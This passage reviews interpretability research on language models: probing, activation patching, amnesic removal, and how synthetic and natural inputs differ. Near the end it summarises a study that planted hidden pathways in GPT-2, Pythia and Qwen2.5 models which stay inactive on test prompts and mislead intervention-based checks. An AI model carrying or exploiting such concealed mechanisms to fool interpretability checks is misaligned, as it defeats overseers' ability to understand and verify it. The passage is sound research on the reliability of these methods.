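The pattern changed when prompts consisted of questions and answers. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model eight examples, such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", followed by a test question, and measured each part of the example separately. They also used riddles with five answer choices. The table compares these prompts with the grid walks.

| Input | Part measured | Straightening as context grows |
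|---|---|---|
| Grid walk, words or categories | New five-word walk | Rises |
| Countries and capitals | Question | Falls after the first example |
| Countries and capitals | Line break and "A:" | Rises steadily |
| Countries and capitals | Answer | No clear change |
| Riddles | Question | No significant change |
| Riddles | Answer choices | Rises |
| Riddles | Answer | Falls |

Straightening rises where the text continues a familiar pattern, such as another step in a grid walk or another "A:" before a riddle's answer. It falls in the answers themselves. Riddles are ordinary English and grid walks are not, but straightening rises in parts of both, so whether the text is natural doesn't predict these results. The researchers conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for mapping a question to an answer.

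That conclusion is plausible, but the answers may be too short for the measure. Calculating an angle requires three consecutive states, and "Riga" has only one or two tokens, so the curvature at the answer must depend partly on the tokens around it. The LAMBADA result comes from comparing intact passages with shuffled ones, not long contexts with short ones, so it doesn't show that straightening grows with context in natural text.

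### From isolated words to Wikipedia

Even if two curves have the same shape, the underlying states may store information in different directions. Training a probe on one kind of input and testing it on the other checks this directly. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, ran this test on an early stage of processing, in which a model combines pieces of a word.

In one experiment, researchers artificially split words that a model normally reads as one token, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They compared hidden states near the end of the network, one at the last piece of the split word and one at the unsplit word. A high cosine similarity means the model has put the word back together. In Llama-2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

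The probe is meant to predict from an early layer whether this will succeed. It is the direction from the average state of failed words to the average state of successful ones, computed from the worst and best fifths of the words. The researchers fitted it on words without context, then tested it on other words inside sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

At the third layer of Llama-2 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 on words in Wikipedia sentences (chance is 0.5). Across 12 models, each tested at the layer where it had largely assembled the word, the two scores differed by at most 0.04, with a median difference of 0.004. That layer ranged from the second to the eleventh. It was earliest in models with rotary position encoding, which makes the distance between tokens directly available to attention, and later in models that learn a separate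 vector for each position.

Deeper in the network, the same probe lost accuracy on natural text. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, but stayed above 0.8 in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on Wikipedia sentences still worked well in deeper layers, so the information was still there. The first probe probably lost accuracy because information from the preceding words reaches the last piece and changes the directions that separate success from failure.

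Even when the two scores differ little, the isolated-word probe can miss much of the information that is readable in natural text. In its own setting, this probe scored between 0.76 and 0.94 depending on the model, while probes trained on natural text scored between 0.86 and 0.99. The gap was especially large in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, where isolated-word probes scored about 0.75 to 0.80 and natural-text probes scored more than 0.95.

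This experiment concerns how models assemble words, not the meaning of sentences. It suggests that results from artificial input are safest to apply in early layers, before the model has incorporated much context. A probe for a property that depends on context, such as the sense of "Georgia", would need a new transfer test.

### How much the format matters

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) also compared formats, using estimates of intrinsic dimension like those of Cheng and colleagues. Across the layers of 28 models, the dimension of the feed-forward outputs usually rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell when the models answered multiple-choice questions from real benchmarks. The paper also tested Pythia models on artificial prompts with open answers, such as sums and "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17". On these prompts, the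 dimension changed in a similar way but more gradually.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to how models generate open answers. However, the published curves for Pythia's arithmetic come from the residual stream, which the researchers had already found to change more smoothly than the feed-forward outputs on multiple-choice questions. The smoother curve may therefore have nothing to do with the answer format. The two multiple-choice benchmarks shown in most detail also differed, with a sharp peak for cause-and-effect questions and a flatter curve for science questions.

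Some broad patterns hold across formats. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that states compress and then expand again with or without chat templates, in five languages, and while models write their own answers. A pattern this general helps describe transformers but can't show much about a particular text. Jiang and colleagues use a similar name for a more specific result, the compression and expansion they measured between tasks.

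Format therefore seems to matter most for measurements tied to a position that running text lacks, such as the last separator or the answer.

### What a fair comparison has to control

Synthetic and natural inputs usually differ in several ways at once, and each of these differences can change a curve over depth.

The number of possible inputs accounts for most of the contrast that Information Emergence found between lists and sentences, and it also affects intrinsic dimension. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated 17-word English sentences from a fixed pattern with 12 open positions and 50 possible words for each. In one version, they chose all 12 words independently. In another, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of four, which left only three independent choices. Length, grammar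 and word frequencies stayed the same, yet the intrinsic dimension in trained Pythia models differed by about 25 between the two versions. An experimenter who compared a restricted artificial dataset with varied natural text could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of meaning.

Shuffling text is a common control for meaning, but whether shuffled text looks simpler or more complex than natural text at the same layer depends on the measure. Lee and colleagues confirmed Cheng and colleagues' finding that shuffling lowers intrinsic dimension, but also found that it raises linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to cover 99 percent of the variation. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffles prompts of 1,024 tokens at several scales, which is more informative than comparing only intact and random order.

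The number of tokens in a word affects how deep in the model its meaning emerges. Experimenters often choose single-token words, as Park and colleagues did, but natural text contains many names and rare words that are split into several tokens. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2 7B had largely assembled two-token words by its third layer and six-token words by its seventh. GPT-2 XL reached the same point at its eighth layer for two-token words and its eighteenth for four-token words. Part of any apparent delay in natural text could therefore come from assembling words that are split into several tokens.

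Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, separated the effects of vocabulary and sentence structure by comparing four kinds of input: natural sentences, lists of real words, sentences with invented content words, and lists of invented words. They measured whether 16 models represent the same inputs as similar, by correlating the distances between states in one model with those in another. The correlation was highest for natural sentences, followed by lists of real words (0.38), sentences with invented content words (0.34) and lists of invented words (0.31). Removing only the real content words or only the sentence structure therefore lowered the correlation.

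In a related test, Wu and Khosla scrambled the words of each sentence for only one of the two models. In the next-to-last layer, this lowered agreement between the models from 0.47 to 0.22, while a paraphrase lowered it only to 0.44. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, and its effect grew through the middle of the network, so a comparison restricted to early layers would find little difference between natural and scrambled text. Because the test measures agreement between models, the results don't show where a property emerges within one model, but the four-part design would work with other measures. The design's main weakness is that invented words probably split into more tokens than real ones.

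Length matters because a later position can draw on more text and extra examples make a task clearer. Han and colleagues found that decodability rose with the number of demonstrations, by different amounts for different tasks. Two prompts of the same length may contain different numbers of demonstrations, such as two and ten, so an experimenter has to match both the number of tokens and the number of demonstrations.

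Longer synthetic texts tend to repeat more. In a walk of 1,024 words on a grid of 36 words, each word appears about 28 times, far more often than most words in a story. Few-shot prompts repeat their template even when the examples differ. Straightening rose in both cases, so repetition could explain part of what looks like learning a structure.

### A design for a fair comparison

A better test could build on Han and colleagues' part-of-speech tasks. The natural version would use real sentences that contain all six parts of speech, such as "She quietly sold the old factory to him." For the synthetic version, a program would swap words between sentences only if they have the same grammatical form and number of tokens. This could produce "They loudly ate the legal river near us," where the first verb and first noun are still the third and sixth words.

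Because the program only swaps words, both collections contain the same words equally often. Sentence length, grammar and the position of the answer also stay the same. Both collections should have the same number of different sentences, so that the number of possible prompts is equal. Each prompt should have four examples in which no noun, verb, adjective or adverb occurs twice.

The experiment should vary the format independently:

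| | Same label before every answer | Different label before each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | Natural text, repeated template | Natural text, varied template |
| Exchanged words | Synthetic text, repeated template | Synthetic text, varied template |

All the labels should have the same number of tokens and end in a colon. The experimenter would record the state at the last colon, before the answer, and train a linear probe at every layer to identify which of the six tasks is in the prompt. A classifier given only simple features of the words would provide the baseline, as in Garg's adjustment. The main result would be the layer at which the adjusted score first reaches 90 percent of its maximum. Repeated sampling of prompts would show how much that layer varies by chance.

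If format matters more than naturalness, changing the labels should move this layer further than swapping the words does. The experimenter should also train probes on the synthetic prompts and test them on the natural ones at each layer, and vice versa. If the curves matched but the probes transferred poorly, that would mean the model represents the same information at the same depth but in different directions.

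Predictability is the only difference this design can't remove. A model assigns a much higher probability to "sold the old factory" than to "ate the legal river", and no rearrangement can make the nonsense as likely as the real phrase while keeping it nonsense. If the curves still differed after all the other controls, the cause could be the meaning of the real sentences or the familiarity of their word combinations.

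## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A model doesn't always use what a probe finds, and a probe alone can't show whether it does. In Gemma 3 models, linear probes can identify the task in a prompt at nearly every formatting token, but the states that can transfer the task to another prompt form mainly at the token just before an answer. Tests that alter the states also have limits, because a state that has no effect in a new prompt may still matter in its original one.

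### From decodable to used

Suppose a probe decodes "name the capital" from the state at the second semicolon of "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Egypt,". The model uses that information only if three more things are true: the probe must be responding to the task itself, later layers must respond to the same directions in the state, and they must do so in ordinary runs, not only when an experimenter intervenes.

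Control tasks and selectivity help with the first condition. For the second, Barez and colleagues distinguish two tests. Removing the information tests whether the output depends on it, and patching it in tests whether it is enough to produce the output. The two tests can give different results. If a model stores task information at two positions, removing it from one may not change the output, even though patching it in at either would be enough to produce the output.

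*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers broke the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how much they influenced the model's answer, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Switching off features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Switching off the same number of features that ranked high only on matching the probe flipped 6 percent, and switching off random features flipped 1 percent.

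Models also differ in how much they use what a probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for a concept's parent category were readable and influenced the predicted words in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they were often readable but had little influence.

### Task identity at every token

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares probing and patching at the same tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 14 short tasks included antonyms, capitals and picking the last of five words. Every example had "Q:" before the input and "A:" on a new line before the answer, so all the tasks shared five formatting tokens: the two letters, their colons and the line break.

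The researchers trained a linear probe at each combination of layer and token to identify the task, using 100 states per task and holding out a quarter for testing. Random guessing would be 7 percent accurate. Once the prompt contained a complete example, the probes were almost perfectly accurate at all five formatting tokens.

For patching, the researchers extended Hendel and colleagues' method for extracting task vectors. They saved the state at one formatting token and inserted it at the matching token of a prompt without examples, after searching for the best layer. The state at the colon before the answer restored performance on most tasks. States from the other four tokens gave close to zero accuracy on most tasks. Exceptions included picking the first of five words, which the model can do by copying the start of the input.

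The probes may have identified tasks by their vocabulary, since a translation prompt contains French words and a capitals prompt doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. But the lists and answers in those tasks still differ in length. Picking the first, middle or last of five words gives a one-word answer, while reversing three words gives a three-word answer. These lengths sort the nine tasks into five groups, so a probe that detected only length could reach 5/9, or 56 percent. Only accuracy above that is evidence that the states distinguish the operations themselves.

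In a middle layer of the 27B model, the researchers trained classifiers on the four tokens where patching failed to transfer the task, then tested them on the colon, where patching worked. They used a larger set of tasks, including some with longer answers. The classifiers scored 75 percent on list operations and 100 percent on everything else, against a chance level of about 3 percent. The directions that identify the task are therefore largely the same at the colon and the other four tokens, but their presence isn't enough for a patch to transfer the task.

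The effect also depends on where the state is inserted. The state of the colon after "Q" failed to restore tasks when the researchers left it at its own position, but it partly restored some when they moved it to the colon before the answer. That state must therefore contain some usable task information before the model reads the query, even though the same-token test did not detect it.

### When a transplant fails

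Patching worked poorly on two of the 14 tasks in all three Gemma models. In these tasks, the model has to count the colours or fruits in a list, so the answer for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". The models improved substantially with more examples, so they must have been using information about the task. Yet patching in a task vector from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves produced. Failed patching therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't using the information.

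Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate results that one state can't hold. Patching a middle layer also overwrites any information about the query already stored at the final colon. These explanations are reasonable for counting, but they fit the Qwen3 results less well. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same broad contrast between readable and transferable information, but four tasks fell below the halfway mark. The two additional tasks were English–French translation and picking the first of five words, which needs no counting.

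The result can also depend on the method. Function vectors reproduced the main pattern in Qwen3 but restored no tasks in Gemma 3, where replacing the whole state had worked. The researchers suspect that Gemma's normalisation and the growing size of its hidden states make an added vector too weak to have an effect. Someone who had tried only function vectors might have concluded that Gemma 3 has no transferable task state.

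Such a state does not always last through a longer answer. One task turns "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes" by taking an antonym, a capital and a translation. On mixed tasks like this, patching the colon supported only the first item. The effect lasted longer on some tasks that rearranged a whole list or repeated one operation.

The next part of a mixed task seems to become available at the comma before its answer. When the researchers replaced the state at that comma with the state from the matching comma in a full prompt, the Gemma models got the next answer right 30 to 46 percent of the time and the Qwen3 models 20 to 29 percent. When they used the colon's state instead, accuracy was below 0.5 percent in all six models. Even the matching comma's state rarely helped with later answers, where accuracy was at most 2 percent.

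Li and colleagues describe the widespread task signal as inert, much as Lepori and colleagues did for word grids that models represented but couldn't use. Li's group bases this on finding that most states carrying the signal don't work in another prompt. They didn't test whether removing the signal from a complete prompt makes the answers worse.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a removal test of this kind. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's hidden states, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did not do noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered states and measured how well it predicted words.

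With the words visible in the input, BERT predicted 94 percent of them correctly. Removing the directions that encode 12 broad parts of speech after the last layer reduced this to 62 percent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90 percent. A probe could read where phrases end with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent from always choosing the more common label. But removing this information made no practical difference, so BERT's output layer apparently didn't use it. Phrase boundaries mattered somewhat in the middle layers when the words were hidden.

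For parts of speech, removal and probing can point to different layers. With hidden words, probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the top, but removing this information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. With visible words, probes read parts of speech with more than 80 percent accuracy in every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11. Later layers can also rebuild removed information. After removal from any of the first seven layers with visible words, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A small effect from removal in an early layer therefore doesn't show that the layer's information was irrelevant.

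The method's weakness is how much it removes. For syntactic relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from states of 768 numbers. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran three of the tests and compared the original method with mean projection, which removes one direction per label. Each direction runs from the average state for all other labels to the average state for that label. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any removal.

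| Property | Original method | Equal number of random directions | Mean projection | Equal number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

In the first two rows, random removal did more damage than the original method, so the large drops are not evidence that BERT uses grammar. Mean projection and LEACE, which provably removes all linearly readable information about the property, both did more damage than their random controls every time. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but for syntactic relations the loss is 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, down from 85 with the original method.

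*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between completeness (removing all of the property) and selectivity (leaving everything else unchanged, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the term). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but removes none of the property. Linear removal can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of two countries that may share a continent, the procedure would find nothing to remove from the first two numbers, so the information would remain.

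### Accurate probes in early layers

A probe may also be accurate because it detects a property other than the intended one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than the true ones. We'd expect this if they detected whether the words belong together, since "Paris" and "France" belong together in "Paris is not in France" too. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. Relying only on the near-perfect score at layer 4 would therefore have placed a general representation of truth several layers too early.

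Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, tested probes from one layer on other layers. They studied jealousy in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using pairs of short stories. In one pair, the narrator sings badly and the next performer either excels or also fails. Each probe was the average difference between the model's states for the two versions. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, with occasional high peaks, and settled near 100 percent in the middle-to-late layers. Probes from the early peaks did poorly on later layers, which they attribute to superficial cues such as sentence length.

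That may be right, but poor transfer could also mean that the model moves the same information into other directions. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) examines this possibility by training one probe on layers 20 to 31 and testing it on layers 0 to 19 to see whether the later format already exists in the earlier layers.

The late-layer probes in the jealousy study could have succeeded by reading the answer the model was about to give. The prompt asked whether the other person's advantage was "High" or "Low", and the researchers read the model's state just before it answered. They also kept only pairs that the model judged correctly.

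Their steering results are better evidence that the models use this information. Adding or subtracting the directions changed the models' jealousy ratings on new stories, most reliably in the middle-to-late layers, while a direction for the day of the week had little effect. In Gemma-3-12B, removing a direction also lowered the rating. These results support a role for the same layers without relying on probe accuracy, though steering can push the models' internal states further than ordinary text does.

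### Semantic roles before and after fine-tuning

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much a model knows about who did what before anyone trains it to answer such questions. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, then had them find the answer to questions like "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. For the largest, with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, the F1 score was 26.1 with random transformer layers, 44.7 with the pretrained layers kept fixed, and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. The fixed layers therefore achieved

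(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47

of the possible improvement over random layers. The share was higher in the smallest model, at 0.60, because fine-tuning helped it less.

However, the word embeddings could adapt in the first two conditions. When every embedding was fixed except that of the token separating the question from the sentence, the advantage over random layers fell from 18.6 to 3.6 points in the largest model and was no longer significant in the two smallest. Much of the apparent knowledge of roles depended on adapting the embeddings to the task.

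The researchers also switched off neurons that responded selectively to agents. This reduced the F1 score for agents by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium. In the smallest Pythia model tested, it reduced the score by 8.3 points, but it had no clear effect in the largest. Switching off random neurons changed little. The researchers conclude that larger models spread the information over more components, which can cause both ablations and patches to fail.

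These experiments measured a question-answering layer that the researchers had added and trained. They show which neurons that layer relies on, but not whether the model uses semantic roles to predict text. Elazar and colleagues' test comes closer to answering that question because it measures the model's own word predictions.

### Probes ahead of the model

During training, a probe can find an answer before the model can give it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six small transformers on eight tasks, such as reversing digits and multiplication, and fitted a linear probe to the last layer of saved checkpoints. At the last checkpoint before an 85-million-parameter model could reliably reverse five digits, the model got none of the answers right, while the probe predicted 77 percent of the individual tokens correctly.

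The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the probe was scored on each digit, while the model had to get the whole answer right. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get all five digits right only 0.77⁵, or 27 percent, of the time. Billa also found high probe accuracy on number comparisons even with random model weights, so some of the probe's success comes from its own learning. The model's average log probability for the correct tokens started to improve well before its accuracy did, so the output layer may already have been using some of the information, but not enough to get whole answers right.

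*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example from a trained model. In one test, on trials where the model chose the wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct one 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. There was no later layer to use this information, and the output layer still scored a different value higher.

### How patching can mislead

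A successful patch can also be misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce states outside the model's normal range. Suppose a model's states always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first number of the state (1, 0) with the second number of the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so the model would never produce it without the intervention.

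A strange state is harmless if later layers ignore what makes it unusual, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never activates and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. Replacing a whole state, as Li and colleagues did, at least inserts a vector that the model produced, though its combination with the surrounding states may still be new.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers searched for the directions that best change the answer. For the types of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81 to 100 percent of the successes on this task came mainly from the planted pathways. Checking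 for unusual states would not reliably expose these cases, because the misleading states were often closer to normal states than the genuine ones were.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. The detector can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range, so even the low figures don't rule out artificial pathways. The results are most worrying for methods that optimise a direction. Li and colleagues searched only for the best layer, which gave them much less room to find an artificial pathway.

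*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether patching restores the behaviour, whether removal destroys it, and whether the effects carry over to new examples. The task signal in Gemma 3 still lacks a removal test. An experimenter could take complete prompts, remove the directions that identify the task from all the formatting tokens before the final colon, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally many random directions. Removing the task directions from several layers at once would make it harder for the model to rebuild the signal. If accuracy stayed about the same, that would be good reason to call the signal inert. If it fell more than in the random control, the model must have been using information that the transplants couldn't reveal.
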